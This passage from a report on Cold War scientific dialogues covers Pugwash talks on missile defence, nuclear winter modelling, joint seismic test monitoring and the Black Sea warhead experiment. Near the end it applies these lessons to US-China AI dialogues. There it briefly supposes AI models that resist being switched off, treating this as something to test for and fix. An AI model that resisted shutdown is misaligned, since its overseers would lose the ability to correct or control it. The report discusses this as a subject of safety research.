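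Seven Americans then travelled to Moscow for three days of talks at the end of December. They included Doty, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who advised the White House. The Soviet hosts proposed an agenda that included reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". When an American asked Millionshchikov whether he really wanted to discuss this, he said yes. The agenda is better evidence of a change than anyone's memory, because the people who wrote it had refused to analyse the subject four years earlier.

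The change was still limited. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences, and was perhaps overreacting. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and lieutenant general, disagreed that the defences were the cause. He repeated at length that improving them was perfectly moral, and objected that a system too weak to upset the balance would be a "cobweb" that protected nobody. Another Soviet participant said everyone would welcome a perfect shield, though he admitted no existing system came close.

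The Americans had changed their position too. In 1964 they had wanted to ban defences alone, but now Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, agreed that the two governments should discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviets had always wanted. Three Soviet participants, including Shchukin, welcomed this as new. The usual account, in which the Soviets learned from the Americans, leaves out this concession, which probably made the American argument much easier to accept.

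A paper by Wiesner turned part of the meeting into something close to a joint futures exercise. It asked whether both sides could find smaller forces that would leave them feeling at least as secure as the ones they were likely to have in five years, roughly the time needed to build a new system. It then set out four possible courses:

- let both sides build whatever they liked, with cost as the only limit
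- ban defences and freeze offensive weapons
- ban defences and cut offensive weapons
- limit offensive weapons and allow a small defence

The historian Vladimir Khvostov, a former adviser to the Soviet foreign ministry, thought they should concentrate on limiting both offensive and defensive weapons, as the agreements of 1972 broadly did. Millionshchikov was glad that the paper raised questions without claiming to answer them. But he said it was too early to take its ideas to the government, because if he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student and would not be able to answer.

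Doty also regretted at the meeting that the two groups had not kept in close contact over the previous three years, and the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. These remarks are reasons to doubt that scientists persuade each other and then quickly persuade their governments.

Contact increased as official talks came nearer. In February 1969 the American physicist Bernard Feld suggested topics for that autumn's Pugwash conference in Sochi, including the number of missiles needed for deterrence and the problems of freezing offensive and defensive weapons (Feld, 1969, *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*). The two sides had become friendlier too, and Time magazine described Millionshchikov at Sochi lunging after a Frisbee thrown by an American specialist on Russia. On 30 October the smaller group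 met again in Moscow, less than three weeks before the governments opened their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki.

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty at a summit in Moscow in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two countries agreed to reduce this to one site each.

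### Who could tell the leaders

The Soviet participants were much closer to power than most people who attend such meetings. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Shchukin as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. Georgi Arbatov ran a new institute that studied the United States for the Soviet leadership. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, hosted lunch on the last day, and few scientists had as much access to the leadership as he did.

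Others sat silently at the back of the room, including a colonel general from the General Staff who handled disarmament, a first deputy defence minister, a foreign ministry official and a KGB colonel. Part of the government had therefore already heard the questions, whatever Millionshchikov thought about raising them with it.

Some participants later took official posts, one of the more direct routes to influence described earlier. Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969 and did much of the bargaining over the treaty. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to SALT. Both men already knew how the other side argued, though they might have learned as much in the first weeks of official talks.

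All this shows that the scientists had an opportunity, but proof that they used it is much harder to find. Very little evidence survives of any of them appealing directly to a leader. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994) is a set of notes on a conversation with Matthew Evangelista, the political scientist who has studied the question most closely. He had worked in the Soviet archives and found less evidence there than one might hope. The scientists may still have spoken up, since the Soviet government was very secretive about military advice. But without more evidence, nobody can trace the argument from a particular conversation to a particular decision.

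Supporters of such dialogues have tended to make confident claims where evidence is lacking. In *Arms control physics*, the physicist von Hippel credits Millionshchikov and the Soviet fusion scientist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government to accept limits on missile defence after the talks of 1964. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, because he belonged to a later group of American scientists who worked with Soviet colleagues.

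British Pugwash (2025) makes broader claims for the movement. It credits Pugwash with a part in ending the Vietnam War, because a 1967 meeting helped make a secret approach possible. But that December Millionshchikov told the Americans that private attempts at mediation had failed, and the war lasted until 1975. British Pugwash also says that a study group on conventional forces helped lead to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although the group studied a different kind of weapon.

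### Evangelista's case and its rivals

*Unarmed forces* (Evangelista, 1999) makes the most careful case for the scientists' influence. Only a few people decided Soviet policy on missile defence, and the scientists had personal or institutional connections to them. Soviet leaders came to understand the American argument in the years when Soviet scientists were making it, and Soviet officials later used it in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista considers the other reasons for accepting limits and concludes that none was decisive.

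His publisher presents the book as a reply to observers who thought such movements had almost no influence and credited the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. A review in *Physics Today* calls his argument powerful but warns that anyone who makes it risks being accused of revisionism. Officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

American officials were making the same argument, which is a serious problem for Evangelista's account. On 16 January 1964, the same month as the Udaipur conference, William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. A former Soviet negotiator describes the lunch in an article for PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organisation.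 He says Moscow opposed the idea at first but that the American reasons eventually reached its leaders, and he traces the later negotiations to these official consultations. Johnson and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were also exchanging confidential messages in 1964, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, so the governments did not need scientists to put them in touch.

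The scientists are hard to separate from the officials. American officials briefed Doty's group before the Moscow meeting, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Most of the government's specialists on Russia thought the best result would be getting the Soviets into official talks. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, advised the scientists to keep their distance from the US embassy and to find an interpreter elsewhere. Doty then told his hosts that the group spoke as individuals, but that its views on strategy were close to the administration's.

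The scientists did have one advantage over the officials, which was that Wiesner and Ruina had advised their own government against missile defences. Wiesner had also criticised the American system in *Look* magazine. A Soviet listener might suspect McNamara of trying to stop a Soviet programme, but would find it harder to suspect Wiesner, who was trying to stop the American one too. His public opposition was some evidence of his own sincerity, though not of his government's. American articles about missile defence were also available in Moscow and persuaded some Soviet citizens who had never attended a Pugwash meeting. But those readers were unusually independent, and most of the articles discussed American interests. At a meeting, an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union and answer objections.

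Another possibility is that Soviet leaders gave up missile defence because it didn't work. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, who worked for the National Security Council, advised the White House that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. It later emerged that its designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles, and Unredacted quotes the judgement that the system was "hopelessly inadequate". If the leaders knew this, they could have given it up because it had little value, without believing that defences were dangerous.

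Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an agreement because they hoped a success in arms control would improve relations with Washington. Kohler told the scientists in 1967 that Soviet defence spending had reached at least 10 percent of national income. He thought Kosygin might see the difficulty this caused but doubted that Brezhnev or the military did. The American decision to build a missile defence gave Moscow another reason to bargain, since a treaty would now limit an American system as well as a Soviet one.

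The wish for an agreement cannot fully explain the treaty, because leaders who thought missile defence had a future could have sought a different agreement that left it alone. But combined with pessimism about the technology, it explains the treaty quite well, since leaders could then improve relations by limiting a weapon they thought was useless. This explanation depends on what Soviet leaders believed about their own system by about 1970, and the surviving evidence is inconclusive. Evangelista thinks many of them were still too optimistic. If so, the scientists' argument may have been essential. If the leaders' technical advisers had already given up hope, the leaders would probably have signed anyway. These two possibilities seem about equally likely.

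Soviet leaders' use of American arguments doesn't show that they were persuaded by them. They might have repeated the reasoning about first strikes because they accepted it, or merely to show Washington they were ready to deal. During the 1960s, Soviet strategy moved from striking first in a crisis towards ensuring that the country could strike back, which would have made the argument easier to accept. Keldysh argued for this kind of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive weapons. But much of the pressure for the wider change in strategy came from the military, so scientists probably weren't its main cause.

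### Six claims about what dialogue does

The case supports some common claims about unofficial dialogue much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence from this case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants produce new policy ideas | None | The Americans had worked out their argument before they arrived |
| Participants change their views | Strong | Millionshchikov moved from refusing to analyse limits to proposing them for discussion |
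| They would not have changed without the dialogue | Weak | They had few other chances to discuss the subject, but some outsiders changed their views by reading |
| Their ideas reach and influence the government | Weak | They had excellent access but left almost no record of their advice |
| Governments share information and participants form ties | None for information, strong for ties | The scientists became friends but revealed little about Soviet plans |
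| The result serves both sides | Weak | The treaty improved relations but probably did little to slow the arms race |

The record from Moscow shows that the exchange of information failed because the scientists could not disclose their own governments' secrets, and some probably didn't know them. Doty explained that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers and had described its planned defence in detail, and he asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop building. Millionshchikov answered with general remarks about peaceful intentions. Rathjens asked about the "Tallinn line", a Soviet system that might have been built to shoot down bombers, missiles or both. He warned that without an answer the Americans would probably plan for the worst, but nobody answered him. The scientists could still correct simple mistakes. When the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa said that the United States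 had rocket bases in Spain and Lebanon, several Americans told him it had no missiles at its foreign bases.

The treaty's direct benefits were also modest. Neither country was about to build a shield that could stop a full attack, so the treaty prevented little in the years just after 1972. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly. The treaty's larger contribution was political, because the two governments now spoke about deterrence in similar terms and had shown that they could negotiate limits on their main weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's advisers valued it mainly as a check on Soviet nuclear forces.

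The treaty required little trust between the two governments. In Moscow, Millionshchikov said that arms reductions were mainly a matter of confidence, which the Vietnam War was destroying. Wiesner replied that mutual trust was important, but that nobody could responsibly base military security on it, so they should ask how an agreement would work without it. The treaty could work without it because each country could check the other's compliance from outside its territory, using satellites and other equipment, and because missile defences need large radars that are hard to hide.

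Trust between individuals helped because Soviet scientists who believed that Doty and Wiesner were sincere had a reason to listen to a strange argument several times. In the terms defined at the start, liking helped to spread a belief about a shared danger, while the agreement itself relied on each side's ability to detect cheating. Similarly, Christiansen, who spent ten years working with Pugwash and a similar project, thinks, based on more recent conflicts, that unofficial talks do less to build trust than to suspend mistrust long enough for people to talk.

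### Propaganda and control

Critics at the time worried, with some reason, that Moscow was using Pugwash to influence the West. In Pugwash's early years the Soviet government hoped to spread propaganda through the conferences, and it decided who could attend. Evangelista's earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), cites files showing that the question of sending a delegation to one meeting in 1960 went before the Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Even in December 1967 the participants spent a whole day on Vietnam, and Millionshchikov asked the Americans to help publicise the political programme of the National Liberation Front, which was fighting American troops.

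Eaton, a Pugwash patron who openly praised Khrushchev, made it even harder for the three Americans on the organising committee to get US officials to take them seriously. The historian Sachse describes newspaper reports from September 1960 in which Eaton said that "his" next conference would take place in Moscow because the US State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The strongest reaction came from the three Americans, not from the US government. Kraft and Sachse (2020) also find that Pugwash scientists had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while their critics at home called them communist stooges.

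The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research organisation, makes the more general objection that campaigns for nuclear disarmament put pressure on democracies and hardly affect dictatorships. This is a good argument about such campaigns, since Soviet citizens could not vote out a government that ignored them. But Pugwash needed to reach only a handful of people in the Soviet Union. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista argues that a closed, centralised government can be easier to influence in this way. After 1989, Soviet supporters of disarmament were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get the government to adopt them, because they had to win over more people.

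Soviet control of the delegations may even have helped the American argument to spread, because an official watching for disloyalty has to describe what people said. The defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the KGB all sent observers in December 1967, and these observers could have passed the case against missile defence on to their superiors. Evangelista suggests that an earlier Soviet participant who worked for the KGB could have reported directly to the top leadership. Without observers, the talks would have been freer, but only the scientists could have relayed the ideas.

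An intelligence officer might have reported the argument for limiting missile defence as an American trick, but nobody has found the reports. Surveillance also made it dangerous for Soviet scientists to disagree with official policy. They supported enough of the government's positions to keep their places in the delegation, while showing the Americans that they wanted a compromise. By the mid-1960s the government had loosened its control somewhat, which may be why a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official could contradict each other in public.

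On missile defence, the main idea travelled from the United States to the Soviet Union, which is hard to square with the view that Pugwash served only Moscow. A critic could reply that the Americans gave up their demand for a ban on defences alone and accepted the Soviet position that any deal should cover both offensive and defensive weapons. In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's staff prepared for the charge that the treaty was a bad bargain that left the United States with a worthless missile-site defence and a useless one around Washington, while doing nothing about future Soviet offensive weapons.

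### How the treaty ended

The ability to detect cheating outlasted good relations. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Relations were very bad at the time, but neither side left the treaty. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, more than a decade after the Cold War ended. Burr (2001) wrote in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that the Bush administration considered a national missile defence essential and was determined to remove the treaty's strict limits. By then the administration's main concern was an attack by a smaller country with a few missiles, against which a limited defence might work. The argument American scientists had first made for limits was about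 two large arsenals, and it no longer persuaded their government.

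## Joint research on a shared danger: nuclear winter and test monitoring

At the Pugwash conferences, American scientists tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues with an argument. In the 1980s, scientists from the two countries also began to produce evidence, sometimes jointly and sometimes in parallel. Some calculated how a nuclear war would affect the climate. Others set up instruments near nuclear test sites, and later beside a warhead, to find out whether one country could check that the other was keeping its promises.

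### Smoke and sunlight

The theory of nuclear winter grew out of an issue on nuclear war that *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, planned for 1982. Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* describes how the editors asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere. Crutzen and John Birks realised that burning cities and forests could produce enough smoke to darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how cold the ground would get. Their study, published in *Science* in December 1983, is known as TTAPS, after their initials.

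They assumed how many weapons would explode and where, estimated the smoke and dust, and calculated how much sunlight would get through and the resulting temperature at the surface. After a war of several thousand megatons, land temperatures could fall from a normal average of about 13°C to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons over cities could keep the ground below freezing for months, because cities contain so much flammable material.

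The result implied that even a country that destroyed its enemy's arsenal in a surprise attack would suffer the consequences, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* explains. In the earlier worked example, a shared danger encouraged restraint only if each state believed that its own actions were dangerous. Nuclear winter met that condition because the smoke would spread no matter who fired first.

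But the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or oceans. Oceans store a lot of heat, so the team expected the real cooling to be smaller, especially near coasts.

Sagan announced the findings at a conference in Washington at the end of October 1983, and Soviet scientists joined the discussion from Moscow by satellite television. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, had simulated a similar war using a three-dimensional model with winds and a simple ocean. In their simulation, temperatures over the northern continents again fell by tens of degrees.

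This agreement was less independent than it looked. Aleksandrov had worked with American climate modellers in the United States, and the Soviet model was a simplified version of one of theirs, with grid cells more than 1,000 kilometres across. He and Stenchikov also took their smoke estimates from the American work, so they could test whether winds and oceans would prevent the cooling, but not whether the fires would produce that much smoke, which was one of the least certain steps.

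Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, went further and alleged that the KGB had planted the theory to stop the United States deploying new missiles in Europe. The KGB may well have promoted it, but Western scientists did the original work, and later American models with better physics also predicted substantial cooling.

The theory was also awkward for the Soviet government at home. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) finds that it resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing the article, describes how Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, held demonstrations about nuclear winter, and how Brodsky was tried for "aggravated hooliganism". According to Rubinson, the authorities had refused to tell the public about the theory and became alarmed when people used it to criticise Soviet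 policy as well as American.

### How the estimates changed

Researchers soon replaced the model of a single column of air with better ones. SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, led the largest international effort, which involved some 300 scientists from more than 30 countries and reported in 1985. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at an American climate research centre, published milder estimates the next year, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". The TTAPS team revised its own figures in 1990. In 2007 Stenchikov, by then working in the United States, studied the question again with Alan Robock and Luke Oman.

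| Study | Approximate cooling over land |
|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 28 to 38°C below the normal average |
| SCOPE, 1985 | 20 to 40°C in continental interiors after a summer war |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | 10 to 15°C on average in summer |
| TTAPS team, 1990 | 10 to 20°C on average in northern mid-latitudes in summer |
| Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007 | More than 20°C in much of North America and 30°C in much of Eurasia in summer |

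The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are averages and others describe the worst-affected regions, and the studies assumed different amounts of smoke. Even the smaller ones were alarming, because a drop of a few degrees in the growing season can ruin a harvest. SCOPE concluded that more people might starve than die in the explosions. Malone's *Nuclear Winter* reports that Turco and the Soviet physicist Georgy Golitsyn reviewed and reaffirmed SCOPE's findings in 1988, and that the United Nations accepted a report on the subject that year without dissent.

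US government analysts also took the danger seriously. An internal study found that smoke could block 90 percent or more of the sunlight in the northern hemisphere and cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text that the blog ohomen171 (2024) reposted.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes how research largely died down after the 1980s. Scientists still disagree about how much soot modern cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

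Sagan had used the early figures to argue for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 warheads, a level below which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). That number depended heavily on the smoke estimates, so critics of the science could easily attack the policy too. He might have persuaded more sceptics by giving a range of thresholds and explaining what would change that range.

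### Did the research influence Gorbachev?

In 2000 Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Von Hippel also says in a Retro Report film that Gorbachev said the work had affected his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. The research could plausibly have reached him through Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him and took part in the 1983 discussion with Washington.

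Gorbachev's own statement is better evidence than a scientist's guess about what he thought, but he made it long after the events. He also had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a weak economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. The historian Lawrence Badash concluded that nuclear winter was plausible science that did little to shape policy. Rubinson thinks it had more influence, and Knoblauch suggests it may have given Gorbachev one more reason to reduce military commitments.

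The arms agreements of the time fit the weaker claim better. The treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles but only a few percent of all warheads. Tens of thousands remained, far more than Sagan's threshold. Fear of a nuclear winter may have made Gorbachev more willing to negotiate, but it can't explain the terms he agreed to. The research most likely strengthened a view he had already reached for other reasons.

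Badash argues that the Reagan administration drew a different lesson from the same science, using nuclear winter to support deterrence and even its plan for missile defence. If a nuclear war would be worse than anyone had thought, a government can conclude that it needs either fewer weapons or a more reliable way to prevent an attack. Rivals can therefore agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do.

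### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The second group of scientists studied a narrower question: whether secret underground nuclear tests could be detected. For decades American governments had said they could not accept a complete test ban without that ability. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and said a halt to testing could not be verified.

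Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought private scientists could put seismometers around the Nevada test site. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls realising that nobody would fund a one-sided project that would seem to favour Moscow, and that a colleague suggested doing it in both countries. He drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but the attempt ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing. Von Hippel and Velikhov then organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, and NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement a few days later.

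Velikhov had invited the Americans before he had permission, and Cochran says Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. But the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the research on 9 July, the day the joint team set up its first station. The committee also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a report on television.

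The propaganda motive was real, and at least one American seismologist suspected it at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*. But admitting foreign instruments was also a somewhat credible signal that no secret tests were planned, because a government planning such tests would have had more to lose by admitting the instruments.

The Soviet military reduced that drawback by requiring the Americans to switch off the stations during Soviet tests. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes how an officer flew to each station to seal the equipment before a test and another official came the next day. Because of delays in restarting, the stations were off about half the time after Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

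Under this arrangement, the scientists could still use earthquakes, quarry blasts and tests in Nevada to learn whether stations of this kind would detect a small, unannounced explosion. The three stations stood about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site, with some instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The team also set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons in 1987.

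Early results suggested that the ground was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well. An American study had assumed these conditions when it estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a cheater muffled the explosion in a large cavern.

### The argument over 150 kilotons

The measurements also bore on Washington's repeated accusations during the 1980s that Moscow had committed "likely" violations of their 1974 agreement to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* why these accusations were probably mistaken.

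Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size. The American formula was based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Colder rock under Kazakhstan lets more of the energy through, so a Soviet explosion there looked bigger than an American one of the same size in Nevada. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a size of 300 kilotons. A scientific panel for the US Air Force accepted in 1977 that Soviet readings needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested.

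Random error was a separate problem. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Stations inside the country can pick up additional kinds of wave. If each kind gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, combining *n* estimates reduces the factor to 2 to the power 1/√*n*. Two kinds of wave reduce it to about 1.6. Three reduce it to about 1.5, which narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

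A 300-kiloton Soviet test would have had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit, and about the same chance of appearing to be over 600. A government that cheated could not know in advance which way the error would go. Yet officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, which implied that the Soviets could safely cheat up to that size.

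The Kazakh stations helped with the correction even though they were off during Soviet tests. Seismic waves lose the same amount of energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, so scientists could use recordings of American tests of known size to work out how much to adjust readings of Soviet tests. Cochran reported in 1987 that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

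The Reagan administration was not persuaded and refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the matching stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred monitoring method. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test because it measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried beside the bomb. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal for 12 government-run seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there.

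In 1988 the two governments tried both methods together. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while the Soviet seismic method measured it at 140. American officials said the test had been within the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine think the administration exaggerated the uncertainty because it wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for NRDC, so he wasn't neutral, but they also quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban. Gaffney wrote that some people in the government welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would delay a ban. Better measurements were unlikely to persuade people who objected to the ban itself.

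The project still influenced a treaty. In 1990 the Bush administration stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations, and the Senate unanimously approved the 150-kiloton limit with new verification rules. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, lists the three Soviet seismic stations that the rules assigned to the United States. Two of them, at Arti and Obninsk, began under the agreement between NRDC and the Academy.

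That is unusually direct evidence of transfer, though the United States had already proposed a station at Obninsk in 1979, then withdrawn the offer after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The private project revived the idea and showed that it worked.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov planned their next project on a flight home from Nevada. The US and Soviet governments were arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Soviets wanted to limit them and said inspectors could check such a limit. The Americans, who were ahead in deploying them, said the missiles were too easy to hide. The US Navy also did not want Soviet inspectors aboard or any arrangement that would reveal which ships carried warheads.

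On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, American and Soviet scientists tried to detect a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) says this was the first time either government had knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads. Different radioactive materials emit gamma rays of different energies, so the American detector could identify uranium-235 and plutonium-239 through the launcher's casing. Soviet helicopters picked up neutrons from the plutonium at up to 76 metres.

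*The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) reports that the American detector had to be within about a metre of the warhead, that two of the Soviet systems failed to find it, and that shielding could have hidden it from every detector. The experiment did not support one Soviet academician's claim that warheads were detectable from kilometres away. Checking a treaty would have required getting close to each launcher, which the US Navy opposed.

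Even the time limit was hard to enforce. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over the Americans to make sure they kept to it. The team still recorded for about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods.

Cochran soon afterwards told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Moscow might take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships if Washington did too. Powell wrote back in December 1989 with three objections, including that nobody had found an effective way to verify such a step. Less than two years later President Bush ordered the weapons ashore anyway, and Gorbachev announced a similar withdrawal the following week. Both acted without a treaty or joint inspections, soon after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The experiment may have made the idea more familiar, but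 it did not resolve Powell's objection about verification.

The same technical problem came up again in July 2026, when Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* mentioned the experiment in discussing how to prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

### Two ways for evidence to matter

The climate research could make both governments more afraid of a nuclear war, and the monitoring projects could ease each government's worry that the other would cheat. In the worked example, either change lowered the level of trust needed for restraint.

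Monitoring research had the clearer effect on policy, because a treaty could include a particular monitoring station, while no part of a treaty can be traced to nuclear winter research. But verification is useful only to governments that are at least considering an agreement. The US government had plenty of evidence that it could monitor a test ban and didn't want one, while Gorbachev had stopped testing before the first American seismometer arrived. Better monitoring could not make the US government want a ban, though a stronger shared fear might have.

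Cochran concluded that politicians who ignore a scholarly paper may pay attention to scientists working in the field with reporters and members of Congress watching. Three congressmen saw the explosions in Kazakhstan and then toured the disputed Krasnoyarsk radar with Velikhov, and three attended the Black Sea experiment. This publicity helped the projects but also made them harder to separate from Gorbachev's public relations.

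### When sharing knowledge exposes secrets

The Black Sea team concluded in 1990 that its measurements had revealed no sensitive details of the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had compared the readings with a library of American designs to find the closest match. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon that relied on highly enriched uranium. He thought this did not harm Soviet security, but an outsider without the library could not have judged how much the readings revealed. Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, had strongly opposed lending the warhead, but Gorbachev overruled him.

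Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has examined when such risks prevent cooperation. In a 2024 study, which Hatz summarises, he compares successful and failed US attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He finds that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter. For complex technologies, sharing general information isn't enough. Engineers have to work together closely, which may expose each side's secrets.

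A permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, shows the difference between recommending a safety measure to a rival and helping to build it. An official can recommend the lock in a speech, but a state that helped build it into a rival's warhead would have to know how the warhead works and reveal something about its own locks.

By this standard, nuclear winter was the easiest subject for joint work, because the physics was public and the modellers could invent a list of targets. The seismic project came closer to military secrets, which the Soviets protected by turning the stations off. The warhead measurement carried the most risk, and it went ahead because a leader ordered it. The most revealing research needs a good deal of trust before it can start, which makes it difficult to use joint research to build trust.

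AI differs from these cases in ways that make cooperation harder. Governments owned the warheads and test sites, but private companies hold much of the most important knowledge about advanced AI. A company might fear that a joint study would help its domestic competitors as well as a foreign state. AI is also digital and hard to detect, as Hatz notes. A copy of a model emits no neutrons for inspectors to measure, and its owner can change it after an inspection.

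The danger from AI is also harder to model than nuclear winter. The TTAPS team knew how smoke absorbs sunlight and could check parts of their work against dust storms on Mars. Nobody has equivalent equations for loss of control, and the AI systems that would matter most may not exist yet. Two teams could also agree because they shared a mistaken assumption, as the Soviet and American modellers could have about smoke.

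AI researchers have the advantage that rival laboratories can repeat each other's tests. If they use systems that anyone can download, neither country has to open its most advanced laboratories. Testing whether a model resists being switched off would reveal fairly little about how a company trains its own systems. Working together to fix such resistance in those systems could reveal a great deal, and Ding's findings suggest that this work would have to wait for more trust.

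## What the US-China AI dialogues do

Participants in the unofficial AI dialogues between Americans and Chinese mostly compare definitions, discuss hypothetical incidents and write recommendations. The dialogues have produced nothing like the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. The one between Brookings and Tsinghua has the fullest public record.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua held a session on governing AI at its World Peace Forum. Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao describes this in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general, founded the dialogue, according to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues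 Regarding AI* (2024).

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, says its founders feared an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had shown how quickly AI was improving, and the two countries hardly talked about the subject. The founders also hoped that any norms the two leading powers worked out would spread to other countries, as Meserole thinks nuclear norms had.

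The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Private funding makes the dialogue less vulnerable than the earlier US-China nuclear talks, which a Pentagon agency paid for and then stopped supporting. The teams have met about twice a year, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. The 9th, 12th and 14th rounds took place in Munich in February, around the time of the city's annual security conference. Neither institution appears to have announced a 15th.

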